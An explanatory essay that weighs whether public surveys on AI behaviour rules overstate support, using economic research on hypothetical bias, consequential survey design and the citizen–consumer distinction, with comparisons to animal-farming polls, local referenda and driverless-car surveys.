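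The bias also depends on how researchers ask the question. In the review by Kanya and colleagues, the average ratio of stated to actual value was 5.10 when surveys let people name any sum and 1.15 when they asked people to vote in a hypothetical referendum. Questions about AI rules look more like referendum questions, but the lower figure comes from only eight comparisons. Other yes-or-no questions about paying a set price had an average ratio of 3.08, so a yes-or-no format does not remove the bias by itself. Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the stated value. Their model predicted almost no overstatement for a stated value of $10, a ratio of 1.5 at $21.50 and a ratio of 2 at $32.50.

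Researchers disagree most about how the type of good affects the bias. A private good, such as a box of chocolates, benefits whoever buys it, whereas a public good, such as a clean river, benefits people whether or not they pay. An AI rule is closer to a public good because it applies to every user. Kanya and colleagues report average ratios of 4.92 for purely public goods and 2.49 for purely private ones. But Atozou and colleagues found nearly identical medians, 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones, and the type of good had no significant effect after they controlled for other features of the studies. They also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Foster and Burrows that found a larger bias for private goods. On this evidence, a developer can't assume that the bias is larger for AI rules just because they affect everyone.

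### Looking good and supporting good causes

A more promising explanation is that people exaggerate when an answer reflects well on them. *Good girl – bad boy* (Halvorsen 2010) models how social norms, moral norms and the image people want to project can make what they report differ from what they do. Respondents may want to impress the interviewer, but even someone filling in an anonymous form may exaggerate because she likes to think of herself as a person who protects children.

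Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter (2011), in *Self-Image and Valuation of Moral Goods*, tested this idea by comparing a moral good, a contribution to a project run by the conservation charity WWF, with an ordinary one, a restaurant voucher. In their model, people enjoy a positive self-image when they behave well, and a hypothetical choice lets them enjoy it without paying. People said they would pay significantly more for the WWF contribution than they did when the money was real, but there was no hypothetical bias for the voucher.

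An earlier experiment by the same pair found that a generous answer can also affect what people do next. Svedsäter and Johansson-Stenman's *Self Image and Choice Experiments* (2003) gave people the same choices about two WWF campaigns in three settings. People valued the contributions most when the choices were hypothetical, less when they chose with real money after answering hypothetically, and least when the money was real from the start. People who had just described themselves as generous may have wanted to live up to that description.

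Many AI rules resemble the WWF contribution more than the voucher. Agreeing that a chatbot should protect vulnerable users, treat groups fairly or tell the truth makes people feel decent, so the bias could be large even though the typical ratio across all goods is modest. The meta-analyses might also disagree about public goods partly because that category mixes morally charged goods with morally neutral ones. But people differ over what is admirable. Someone who prides himself on respecting adults' freedom may exaggerate his opposition to a refusal rule for the same reason that another respondent exaggerates her support.

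Treating all moral satisfaction as an error would also be a mistake. In *The Willingness to Pay-Willingness to Accept Gap Revisited*, Biel, Johansson-Stenman and Nilsson (2011) studied the difference between what people will pay for something and what they demand to give it up. Their experiment used contributions to a good cause, and emotions and moral perceptions could largely explain the difference even though the money was real. People do care about acting well when it costs them money, though not always as much as they say they do.

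### Ignoring what else is at stake

Respondents may also overstate how much they value something because they focus on it and forget their budget and the alternatives. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose among options than when they named a value, and suggest that seeing the alternatives encourages people to think about what they would give up. Participants in Anthropic's pilot voted on one principle at a time and saw no alternatives, whereas those in the Google DeepMind study had to take money from one priority to fund another.

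This neglect may be especially common when lives are at stake, because many people dislike weighing a life against money. In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) asked 651 people to choose between organ transplant policies that differed in cost, lives saved and quality of life. Some respondents first read a warning that people tend to answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones. The warning reduced the amount they would pay to save lives, but not to improve quality of life. Smeele and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the warning made people consider cost more. Nobody actually paid for a transplant policy, however, so the experiment can't show whether the lower amount was closer to what people would really pay.

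### Agreeing by habit, or without a settled view

People also have some tendency to agree with any statement in a survey, which researchers call acquiescence. A survey can offset this by reversing some statements, so that agreeing sometimes means supporting a policy and sometimes opposing it. Acquiescence could have raised the scores in Anthropic's pilot, where participants agreed with most statements. But it can't be overwhelming on the subject of AI, because in a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it.

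Others may answer without having a settled view. In a supplementary appendix to *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) had 506 people choose between two imaginary political candidates and showed them the same pair again later in the same survey. About one in five people changed their choice, even when the candidates differed in party, race, gender, age, education and personal qualities. Those people may still have had a preference, because Jenke and King also found that preoccupied respondents changed their answers more often, including on abortion, a subject on which many people have firm opinions.

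Unstable answers distort a poll differently from exaggeration. Suppose everyone has a real preference but the same small chance of giving the wrong answer each time. If 20% of people change their answer when asked again, that chance is about 11%. A rule with 80% true support would then get only 73% in the survey, because more supporters than opponents give the wrong answer. A rule with 30% true support would get about 35%. Random errors pull every result toward 50%, so the survey already understates support for popular rules. A developer that discounted every majority would understate it further.

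The term "AI" also adds some confusion. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a repeat of a national poll with 500 US adults, followed by interviews that showed different people were judging different kinds of AI. In 2025, the polling company Ipsos had found Americans nearly evenly split on whether products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew Research Center had found far more of them concerned than excited. Respondents can also be undecided about concrete questions. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans about new data centers in their area, 49% were opposed, 21% in favor and 30% neutral.

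### Support for banning slaughterhouses

The best-known example of soft support for a policy comes from polls on animal farming. Sentience Institute's *New poll shows majority uncomfortable with animal farming* (2017) reported a survey of 1,094 US adults. Of those who gave an opinion, 49% supported a ban on factory farming, 47% a ban on slaughterhouses and 33% a ban on all animal farming. When people who said they didn't know are included, 43% supported the slaughterhouse ban. Similar results in 2020 and 2021 made the survey hard to dismiss as a fluke.

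Yet 97% of the respondents in 2017 also agreed that eating meat is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* points to this contradiction and to how few Americans, only about 1%, appear to be vegetarian. It also describes a check by Norwood and Murray (2018), who repeated the question and then asked supporters of the slaughterhouse ban whether they had known that they could not eat meat without slaughterhouses. More than a quarter said they had not, and excluding them reduced support from 47% to 34%.

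In 2022, Rethink Priorities asked about the same ban differently. Its survey told respondents that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal, explained what a slaughterhouse is, gave an argument on each side, and asked people to explain their answers. Among 2,698 US respondents, 15.7% supported the ban and 67.7% opposed it. In a smaller experiment with 700 people, support was 20.4% without the request for reasons and 7.9% with it. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that much of the fall in support came from the description and the arguments rather than from asking people to justify their answers.

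This fall in support shows that many people had agreed to a ban without thinking about what it would do. It doesn't measure hypothetical bias, because nobody in either survey had anything at stake. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that other arguments might have given another result, so the reworded question isn't a neutral standard. Local votes don't settle which figure is right. A slaughterhouse ban got about 36% of the vote in Denver, according to unofficial results in Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309*. Sentient reported that measures against factory farms passed in Berkeley and got 15% in Sonoma County.

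### Whether AI policy polls are as soft

Some evidence counts against comparing AI polls to the animal-farming polls, as people who doubt that the public wants strict AI policy sometimes do. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, using three wordings. Support was 58% with no context, 61% with an argument in favor, and 60% with arguments on both sides. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of many surveys, also found general support for careful management and regulation of AI, but only low to middling trust in companies and governments to do it well.

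Support for an AI pause might be firmer than support for a slaughterhouse ban, for two good reasons. Most Americans eat meat, so a slaughterhouse ban would take away something they buy every week, while a pause would leave them with the AI products they already have. It is also less obvious which answer about AI would please an interviewer. But both reasons are weaker for rules about how a chatbot behaves. A refusal rule takes something away from people who already use the product, and most people would expect others to admire the answer "protect children."

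YouGov's three wordings are a better test than asking one question repeatedly, which would only reproduce that question's faults. But the arguments added to the wordings did not require respondents to give anything up for the pause.

### From an inflated price to an inflated majority

A ratio of 1.35 sounds small, but it can change a vote noticeably. Suppose a safety rule would add a monthly charge to a chatbot subscription, and that people's true willingness to pay for the rule follows a lognormal distribution. This means that the logarithms of the amounts follow a bell curve, so most people would pay a modest sum and a few would pay a great deal. If everyone overstates what they would pay by the same factor, the share who say yes in a survey is:

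measured support = Φ(Φ⁻¹(true support) + ln k ÷ σ)

Here k is the overstatement factor, ln is the natural logarithm, and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms, measures how much people differ. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation.

Suppose σ is 1 and exactly half of the public would support the rule if they really had to pay the charge. Measured support would be about 62% if people overstate their true value by a factor of 1.35, about 76% if they double it, and 86% if they triple it. The result depends heavily on how much people differ, because overstatement changes a person's answer only if the charge lies between their true value and their stated one. If σ were 2, doubling would raise measured support to only 64%.

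The choice of discount can decide whether a rule passes. If measured support is 70% and σ is 1, a factor of 1.35, the median in Murphy and colleagues' meta-analysis, implies true support of about 59%, and the rule would pass. It would fail with a factor of 2, which implies support of about 43%. Murphy and colleagues attribute a calibration factor of 2 to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose own expert panel had doubted that any mechanical correction was possible.

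Neither factor applies directly to a rule that has no price, because a person who approves of a refusal rule has not named a sum to divide by 1.35 or 2. Nobody knows how widely people differ in the number of unhelpful refusals they would accept to prevent one harmful answer, or whether they overstate that number. The formula also assumes that people always overstate their support, which may not be true for AI rules.

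Studies that count yes answers are somewhat closer to surveys about AI behavior. Kanya and colleagues combined 56 comparisons of hypothetical and real surveys and found that the odds of a yes were 2.37 times as high in the hypothetical ones. The odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who say no, so 70% support means odds of 2.33. Dividing those odds by 2.37 lowers support to just under 50%. The same correction would lower 85% support, roughly the cut-off in Anthropic's pilot, to about 70%.

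Even these yes answers were mostly about spending money, and in 154 of the 159 comparisons in the review people paid out of their own pockets. They are therefore an uncertain guide to support for a rule that binds everyone. Someone who would like the rainforest protected may decide not to donate because one gift changes little, yet she might vote for a law that made everybody contribute. Her decision not to donate would then be a poor measure of her support, and a developer that discounted her answer by the same amount would underestimate it.

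## The case that people answer truthfully when the survey counts

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, built a theory of surveys in which people have different reasons to agree to voluntary and compulsory payments. They assume that people who think an answer might influence a decision will answer to get the result they want, just as they would vote. Whether this leads people to tell the truth depends on how the survey asks the question and what they expect to happen as a result. If the theory is right, a developer should focus more on asking questions that people have a reason to answer honestly than on discounting answers.

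### Why a truthful answer can be the best one

Suppose a developer proposes a safety rule that would add $5 a month to every subscription, and asks a sample of users to vote yes or no. One user thinks the rule would be worth $8 a month to her, so she would be $3 better off with it. She doesn't know how the developer will weigh the votes, but she thinks a yes from her makes the rule slightly more likely. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, give a short proof that she should say yes, which comes down to one product:

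gain from saying yes instead of no = (chance of the rule after a yes − chance of the rule after a no) × (value of life with the rule − value of life without it)

Both parts are positive for her, so she should say yes. A man who values the rule at $2 would be $3 worse off with it, so the second part is negative and he should say no. Neither of them has to guess how other people will vote, because other votes can shrink the first part but can't make it negative. Economists call a question incentive compatible when the truthful answer is also the respondent's best answer.

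If the first part is zero, so is the product, and every answer leaves the respondent equally well off. Carson and Groves argue that economic theory then makes no prediction about whether people will answer honestly or exaggerate. They therefore reject much of the evidence behind the meta-analyses. In a follow-up, *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011), they call the usual comparison between paying participants and participants with nothing at stake "completely useless" for judging surveys that might influence policy.

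Proponents of this view also have an explanation for the large gaps between what people say they would donate and what they give. When a charity asks whether people would give, a yes makes a fundraising drive more likely but commits nobody, so people who like the cause have reason to say yes. When the drive begins, some of them hold back and let others pay. The survey then overstates what the cause is worth to people and the donations understate it, so the gap between them is larger than the survey's error.

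The theory fits less well with the finding that people overstate in most experiments, because mistakes should have no particular direction if nothing depends on an answer. Carson and Groves suggest that some participants suspect a yes will bring them further offers. But the wish to look or feel generous would also explain the overstatement, and that wish may persist even when an answer has a small chance of counting. If a yes raises the chance of the safety rule by one in 10,000, the man who dislikes the rule loses, on average, three hundredths of a cent a month by saying yes. Feeling like someone who protects children could easily be worth more to him than that. In *Social preferences or sacred values?*, Chen and Schonger (2022) formally model people who care about the decision itself as well as its consequences. For such people, the chance of affecting the outcome may have to be fairly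 large before it outweighs the pleasure of giving the admirable answer.

### What goes wrong without each condition

The proof fails if respondents don't care about the outcome. Someone who never uses a chatbot and doesn't care what chatbots tell other people gains as much from one answer as from the other.

Respondents must also believe that answering yes can make the proposal more likely to be adopted and will never make it less likely. Someone who is certain that the majority is already settled has no reason to prefer either answer, and someone who expects the company to do the opposite of what the public recommends has a reason to lie.

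If the rule goes ahead, the developer must be able to collect the cost from everyone. If the safety feature were an optional extra instead, a user who was only curious could say yes to get it onto the market and decide later whether to buy it. Carson and Groves point to this pattern in market research, where surveys tend to overpredict sales of new products. With existing products, respondents appear more sensitive to price than real shoppers, as one would expect if they hope to bring the price down.

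The question must also compare a single proposal with the status quo, and the developer must intend to carry out only that proposal. If a yes vote for a narrow rule on refusing questions about medicines might encourage the developer to refuse all medical questions, someone who wants only the narrow rule may vote no. Her answer is truthful about the policy she expects, but the developer will read it as opposition to the narrow rule.

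The offer must also be take-it-or-leave-it. *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a school district that can come back with a smaller funding request after voters reject the first. A voter who prefers the first request to the present budget may still reject it, hoping for something in between. AI developers often revise their rules, so a respondent could reject a tolerable rule in the hope of a better one.

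Vossler and colleagues show that these conditions are enough to make answering honestly in respondents' best interest, but can't prove that no other conditions would do the same. People may also tell the truth out of habit, or because working out which lie would benefit them is too much trouble. The theory therefore doesn't imply that people will lie whenever the conditions aren't met.

### Experiments that change the chance of counting

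Researchers can remove any doubt about what participants want by telling each person how much cash they will receive if a proposal passes and how much it will cost them. *Consequentiality and contingent values* (Poe and Vossler, 2012) reports that across four such studies, 556 of 603 votes (92.2%) matched the voter's financial interest. Most of the mistakes came when the voter had little to gain or lose, but a group of students in Northern Ireland also made mistakes with $2 at stake, which Poe and Vossler cannot explain.

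Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, tested whether a partial chance of counting is enough. Visitors to a sports-card show in Tucson, Arizona, voted on whether everyone in the room should pay $10 and receive a ticket stub from a record-breaking baseball game. If a majority said yes, a roll of a die decided whether the vote would take effect, and the chance differed between groups. In two further groups, a yes majority guaranteed everyone a stub, and the die decided only whether they had to pay for it. The 2004 draft reports these vote shares:

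| What happened after a yes majority | Voted yes | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone paid and got the stub | 45.8% | 96 |
| 80% chance of paying and getting the stub | 41.3% | 46 |
| 50% chance | 48.1% | 52 |
| 20% chance | 44.0% | 50 |
| No chance | 60.3% | 58 |
| Stub guaranteed, 80% chance of paying | 58.2% | 55 |
| Stub guaranteed, 20% chance of paying | 71.4% | 49 |

Support hardly changed as the chance that answers would count fell from certainty to 20%, then jumped when it reached zero. Support also rose when people could say yes and hope to get the stub free. The theory predicts both results for people who respond to incentives, and neither fits the idea that people always tell the truth.

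The experiment is less conclusive than it looks from the table. Most groups had about 50 people, so sampling error could move a share by 14 points either way, and the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of probability. The instructions to the group whose votes had no chance of counting also stressed that the vote was imaginary, which may account for part of the jump. And because voting on a baseball souvenir gives people no opportunity to look virtuous, the experiment doesn't test whether that motive changes their answers.

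An earlier experiment with a more virtuous good had the opposite result. Cummings and Taylor (1998) asked people in Atlanta to vote on paying for booklets that would warn poor households in New Mexico about an environmental hazard, and support varied with the chance that the vote would be binding. Carson and colleagues reply that participants may have expected the booklets to find other funding, which would break the take-it-or-leave-it condition. That is plausible, but people who enjoy supporting a good cause would produce much the same result. Many AI rules appeal to people's moral feelings, so this unresolved disagreement matters more for those rules than the ticket-stub result does.

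The experiment by Vossler and colleagues was closer to a policy survey. In Quebec City, 220 volunteers voted on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland, each of which would cost them between C$10 and C$75. Three groups knew that the researchers could carry out one of the proposals and collect the money. The fourth, the survey group, knew only that policymakers would see the results. For a mid-sized project, average willingness to pay was C$45.05 in the group with the clearest payment rule and C$59.63 in the survey group, 32% more. But the gap was not statistically significant for survey participants who expected the authorities to give their choices more than weak consideration.

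This supports a weaker claim than the original one. In theory, any chance of influencing the outcome should be enough to make people answer truthfully, but the Quebec participants who expected a weak influence still gave overstated answers. Only 30 of the 55 people in the survey group expected a stronger influence, too few to establish that their answers were free of bias. The researchers also did not assign these beliefs at random. People who trust the authorities may be more careful respondents. If so, convincing a skeptic that the survey counts would not improve his answers. Vossler and colleagues looked for statistical signs of this problem and found none, but they could have missed them in such a small group.

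### Surveys checked against real votes

The panel led by Arrow and Solow proposed comparing survey answers with a real referendum, and several researchers have since done so. The closest match comes from Rhode Island, where Johnston (2006) surveyed people about a water supply project as part of the policy process, before a binding vote. At the $250 cost that later appeared on the ballot, 48% said yes in the survey and 46% in the referendum, a difference well within chance. Carson and Groves regard it as the cleanest recent comparison with the ideal case. A conference version of the study, *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda*, emphasizes that the survey and the referendum offered people an identical choice.

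A survey's result can depend on how researchers count undecided respondents. *Externally validating contingent valuation* (Vossler, Kerkvliet and colleagues, 2003) compared a survey in Corvallis, Oregon, with a vote there to raise money for open space. The two matched closely only when the researchers counted undecided respondents as no votes. Suppose 45% of a sample say yes, 35% say no and 20% are undecided. The measure passes with 56% support if researchers leave out the undecided, but fails with 45% if they count them as no votes.

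There is a reasonable case for counting unsure respondents as opponents, because people who are unsure about a new tax may prefer to leave things as they are. The researchers could check this treatment against the election result, but an AI developer has no such check, so it needs to choose a treatment before it sees the answers. In Anthropic's pilot, a "pass" lowered a statement's score much as a "disagree" did. That may be too harsh if people passed because they found a statement unclear, since they might have agreed with a clearer version.

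A survey of all residents can also differ from an election because many residents don't vote. In *A criterion validity test of the contingent valuation method*, Vossler and Kerkvliet (2003) studied another Corvallis referendum, on a property tax increase to improve the riverfront, and used only respondents they had verified as voters.

Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, surveyed people in Middleborough, Massachusetts, about a property tax surcharge for conservation and other local projects. They did this before a November 2010 referendum on the surcharge that most respondents didn't know was coming. They also asked how far people thought officials would take the survey into account. In the referendum, 53.5% voted yes. The slides for the study, *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, put support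 in the survey at 50.7% overall, 57.4% among people who thought their answers might count, and 25.6% among those who thought officials would ignore them.

Vossler and Watson conclude that people who expect to be ignored understate their support, and that excluding their answers makes the survey more accurate. But the doubters may have been real opponents, since a resident who distrusts the town government has reason both to oppose a new tax and to expect officials to ignore him. The town-wide figures can't rule this out, because the survey missed the referendum result by 3 points with the doubters and by 4 without them. The town's six precincts provide better evidence for the researchers' view. Leaving out the doubters reduced the average gap per precinct from about 6 points to about 4, and none of the remaining gaps was statistically significant.

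An AI developer that copied this method would have to decide whether to exclude people who think AI companies ignore the public. This group probably includes many of the companies' strongest critics. Excluding them would hide real opposition if they mean what they say, but keeping them would distort the result if their answers are unreliable.

Hypothetical answers may have understated real ones outside Middleborough too. In *Is Hypothetical Bias a Universal Phenomenon?*, Ehmke, Lusk and List compared hypothetical and real referendum votes in China, France, Niger and two US states. The bias varied significantly by location, and participants in Niger understated what they would pay. AI pilots often cover many countries, so applying the same discount everywhere could create false differences between countries or hide real ones.

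The comparison least favorable to this view comes from Switzerland. Schläpfer, Roschewitz and Hanley, in *Contingent valuation and real referendum behaviour*, used telephone interviews with 816 people about a program to preserve the landscape of a region near Zurich. Three months later, the canton voted on extra money for nature and heritage protection, and 57% approved. The researchers then asked the same people how they had voted, compared this with their earlier answers, and found a strong upward bias in their stated values.

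The Zurich survey did not meet several of the conditions for a truthful answer. Interviewers described the program loosely, named several tax amounts in turn, and then let people revise their final figure, so nobody faced a single take-it-or-leave-it price. The referendum also covered historic buildings. The follow-up took place more than four years after the vote, and only 176 people gave usable answers. The study is therefore weak evidence against the theory, but it is still a useful warning, because public surveys about AI also tend to describe rules briefly and ask many questions in a row. In those respects they resemble the Zurich interviews more than the Rhode Island survey.

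### When a respondent can gain by misreporting

People can have a reason to lie on a question with three or more options, even if everyone believes the survey counts. Suppose a developer asks whether an AI should answer questions about medicines fully, answer them with a warning, or refuse. One respondent prefers full answers, then warnings, then refusals. If she thinks that few people share her first choice and that the real contest is between warnings and refusals, she should choose warnings. The developer will then underestimate support for full answers.

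In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when three or more options could win, every voting rule sometimes gives someone a reason to vote dishonestly, unless it lets one person decide or leaves the choice partly to chance. However, a respondent needs some idea of what others think before she can benefit from lying. Carson and Groves show that if she has no idea, and the option with the most votes wins, she should choose her real favorite. Someone who ranks chatbot replies alone at home may be close to this position, whereas a participant in a deliberative poll has spent hours hearing other people's opinions and so knows more of what she would need to answer strategically.

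Asking many questions creates another opportunity to answer untruthfully. Statements in Anthropic's pilot competed for a limited number of places, so a participant who knew this could have helped her favorites by disagreeing with other statements she also liked. Nothing suggests that participants knew about the limit, but they might learn of it if a developer published the method and used it repeatedly.

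People whose judgments help train language models rarely know how a developer will combine those judgments. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that developing AI systems involves many decisions on which people have conflicting preferences, and that developers usually combine these preferences implicitly or not at all. They recommend comparing methods of combining preferences using social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a group decision.

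The way a developer combines survey ratings can determine whether exaggerating helps a respondent. Suppose ten people rate a criterion for good AI answers from −10 to +10, and the developer uses the average to decide how much weight the criterion gets. One of them thinks the right weight is 2, and the other nine ratings average 1. If she answers 2, the overall average is 1.1. If she answers 10, it is 1.9, which is much closer to the 2 she wants. If the developer used the median, the middle value when the ratings are put in order, she would gain nothing by exaggerating. If her honest rating is above the median, raising it doesn't change the median.

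In practice, few people may calculate like this. One of the paying groups in the Quebec experiment voted without knowing how the researchers would turn votes into a decision. A quarter of its members said that thinking about other people's votes had affected at least one of their own, but the group's willingness to pay did not differ significantly from that of the other paying groups. In the survey group, only one person in 55 reported voting this way. Vossler and colleagues suspect that the task was too complicated, and the policy process too obscure, for people to see how a lie would help. They warn that strategic answers may be more common on hotly debated topics where views are entrenched. Political content is probably one of these topics, and participants in OpenAI's study disagreed with the Model Spec on it more than on most subjects.

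### Doubting that the rule will be delivered

A person can believe that a survey will influence a company's decision and still doubt that the company will do what it decides. Sun, in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk*, extends the theory to such people. In the simplest version of the model, which assumes that they weigh a risky benefit by its average value, they state:

stated value = value if fully delivered × perceived chance of delivery

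Suppose a user would pay $10 a month for a chatbot that reliably protected teenagers, but thinks the new rule has only a 40% chance of working as promised. The most she should offer for the rule is $4, so she votes against a $5 charge. Another user trusts the company completely but values the protection at only $4, so he also votes no. The votes look identical, but better evidence that the rule worked could change only the first user's vote. If it raised her estimate to 60%, the rule would be worth $6 to her and she would vote yes.

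A developer could try to recover her full value by asking how likely she thinks delivery is and dividing $4 by 0.4, which gives $10. But the result depends heavily on her estimate. If she said 20% instead of 40%, the same $4 would imply a full value of $20. Sun therefore proposes pairing the survey with a controlled experiment that helps separate people's values from their doubts.

When respondents give very low answers and cite distrust, valuation researchers often classify the answers as protests and drop them. The Zurich researchers, for example, treated some offers of zero as protests, including those from people who called the referendum in the question completely unrealistic. In Sun's model, such an answer is a reasonable response to a promise the respondent doesn't believe. The same kind of distrust could well affect surveys about AI. OpenAI admits that its models don't always follow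 the Model Spec, so users have good reason to doubt that a new rule will work perfectly.

Distrust lowers support only when a rule has a downside. If the safety rule were free, the first user should vote for it even with a 40% chance of success, because some chance of a benefit is better than none. The downside need not be financial. A respondent may feel sure that a cautious rule would make the chatbot refuse more of her own questions, but doubt that it would keep any teenager safe. She could then oppose the rule despite caring a great deal about teenagers, and a developer that assumed survey answers always exaggerate support for protection would lower its estimate of her concern when it should raise it.

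### How the AI pilots measure up

None of the main formats for consulting the public about AI meets all the conditions for a truthful answer. The table compares three of the pilots.

| Condition | Polis vote (Anthropic) | Four-way ranking (OpenAI) | Deliberative poll (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants think their answers might count | Likely, because the instructions said the results would train a chatbot | Unknown | Unknown; the companies made no public promise to adopt the results |
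| One proposal against the present rule | Partly; people voted on one statement at a time, but statements competed for places | No; people ranked four replies | No; people answered several related questions |
| More support makes the proposal more likely | Yes | Not necessarily; staff and a model turned the rankings into proposals | Not necessarily; each company decided what to do with the results |
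| Everyone bears a stated cost | No | No | No; participants discussed drawbacks but had no cost to bear |

The Polis vote comes closest. A developer could improve on it by asking people to accept or reject one finished rule and promising to follow the majority. Even then, an AI rule usually comes without a compulsory charge, and a question that mentions only the benefits gives a respondent no reason to say no, however strongly she believes that her answer counts. She might honestly say that she would like vulnerable people to be safer, but nobody has asked her what she would put up with to achieve it.

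The main drawback of many AI rules is unhelpful answers, and whether users can avoid it depends on the kind of rule. A hard rule resembles a tax because no user can switch it off, whereas a default is more like a voluntary donation. Someone can vote for a cautious default and then tell the chatbot to ignore it in her own conversations, while it still applies to people who never change their settings. By Carson and Groves's reasoning, surveys should therefore exaggerate people's willingness to live with cautious defaults more than their willingness to live with cautious hard rules, provided that the question describes the refusals. Even a hard rule is less binding than a tax, though, because a user who dislikes it can move to another company's chatbot.

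## The case for asking people as citizens, not as users

Suppose a man votes for a rule that makes a chatbot more cautious, then switches to a rival company's less cautious one. He may have been sincere both times, voting for what he thinks chatbots should do for everybody and switching because of what he wanted from one that evening. Economists who discount survey answers would conclude that his vote overstated his support for the rule. But if he was answering two different questions, a developer that adjusted his vote to match his behavior would misread his opinion.

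### Consumers and citizens

In *The Economy of the Earth* (2007), the philosopher Mark Sagoff makes this argument about environmental policy. He distinguishes what people want as consumers from what they judge right as citizens. A consumer's preference concerns her own life, and how much she would pay is a reasonable measure of its strength. A citizen's judgment concerns what the community should do, so she can give reasons for it and others can argue that she is mistaken. Sagoff therefore criticizes using preferences and willingness to pay to measure environmental value.

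One of his cases is Lewiston, New York, where the federal government buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project. *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, a chapter that went online in 2012, reports residents' belief that radon gas blows through the town when the wind is from the south. An economist could ask what residents would pay to have the waste removed. Their answers would depend partly on their incomes and would not address whether it was right to put the waste near their homes.

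A survey treats the daughter as a consumer if it asks how many unhelpful refusals she would put up with from a chatbot, and as a citizen if it asks what the chatbot should tell an anonymous person about dangerous doses. The second question requires her to consider strangers as well as her father. Most of the AI pilots already ask something like it.

However, according to Resources' *Environmental Economics an Epitaph*, Sagoff also objects that environmental economists substitute hypothetical choices for actual ones. His argument is therefore not a defense of surveys. Citizens form judgments partly by hearing one another's reasons, and someone who ranks chatbot replies alone for a few minutes hears none. Deliberative polls are meant to let participants hear those reasons.

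There is also a moral reason not to copy what people do. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* discusses the argument that human behavior is a poor basis for a machine's rules because it reflects prejudice, ignorance, weakness of will and selfishness. The opposite danger is what Derek Leben calls "morally superior robot villains", machines that follow a moral theory regardless of what the public expects of them.

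### Rules that restrain the people who vote for them

People sometimes want a rule because they expect to behave badly without it. A man may vote for a rule that chatbots must tell users unwelcome truths, although he knows he will enjoy a flattering reply. If he later picks a flattering chatbot, he has done what he wanted the rule to prevent.

Some people would accept a restriction on their own behavior if everyone else had to accept it too. A student might be willing to write her own essays if all her classmates did the same, but not if only she would lose marks. She could vote for a rule that stops chatbots from writing students' essays and keep using one until the rule took effect. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off when they all do it.

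This argument can excuse too much, because if a developer could put every complaint down to temptation, no complaint would count against a rule. The daughter at two in the morning had a need that supporters of the refusal rule may have overlooked, and she wasn't weak-willed. A fairer test is to ask people again when the moment has passed and they know what the rule is like. If the man still supports honest chatbots a week later, his choice that evening is weak evidence against the rule.

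### A judgment still has to count the costs

Economists can reply that a judgment that ignores costs is incomplete, even when people make it as citizens. Money spent on removing waste from Lewiston can't also pay for a hospital, and a citizen who says only that the waste should go hasn't said whether she would give up the hospital. For much the same reason, Arrow and Solow's panel wanted surveys to remind people what else the money could buy. People can also face a cost and still judge as citizens. The Rhode Island voters each faced a $250 charge while deciding what their community should do.

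Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, accepts many of Sagoff's arguments but holds that people share values favoring both consumption and the protection of nature. In his view, they have to settle conflicts between these values as citizens. By the same reasoning, citizens should care whether AI gives other people quick and useful answers.

This strengthens the economists' reply. Suppose a refusal rule prevented one overdose for every 50,000 worried relatives it turned away. A respondent who pictures only the teenager ignores the relatives, and so fails by a citizen's own standards. She could correct this without paying anything, but she would need to know the ratio. Asking users what they would pay to avoid refusals would take the relatives into account, but it would give the most weight to the richest users.

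### What people want from driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the best-known evidence that people judge a rule differently when they imagine buying the product. In an unavoidable crash, a car might have to choose between its passengers and a larger number of pedestrians. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about this choice. *Science* published the final version in June 2016, but the table gives results from the 2015 draft. A "minimizing" car sacrifices its passengers if that saves more lives, and a "protective" car never does.

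| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved for one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy each car if you were riding with a family member? | Median of 19 out of 100 for the minimizing car, 50 for the protective car |
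| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among several programs? | The program that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for buying |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy a driverless car with and without such a law? | Median of 21 with the law, 59 without it |

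The fourth survey fits Sagoff's distinction well. Participants thought cars that minimize deaths were moral and welcomed them on the road, but were less keen to own one. Bonnefon and colleagues call this pattern typical of a social dilemma, for which the usual remedy is a law that binds everyone.

But participants didn't want the law either. Their average agreement with a legal requirement was only about 40 out of 100, even when a car could save ten people. So the surveys show people calling an act moral without wanting the law to require it, rather than voting as citizens for a rule they would avoid as consumers. Similarly, a participant in an AI survey could rank a cautious reply first without wanting a rule that makes every chatbot give it.

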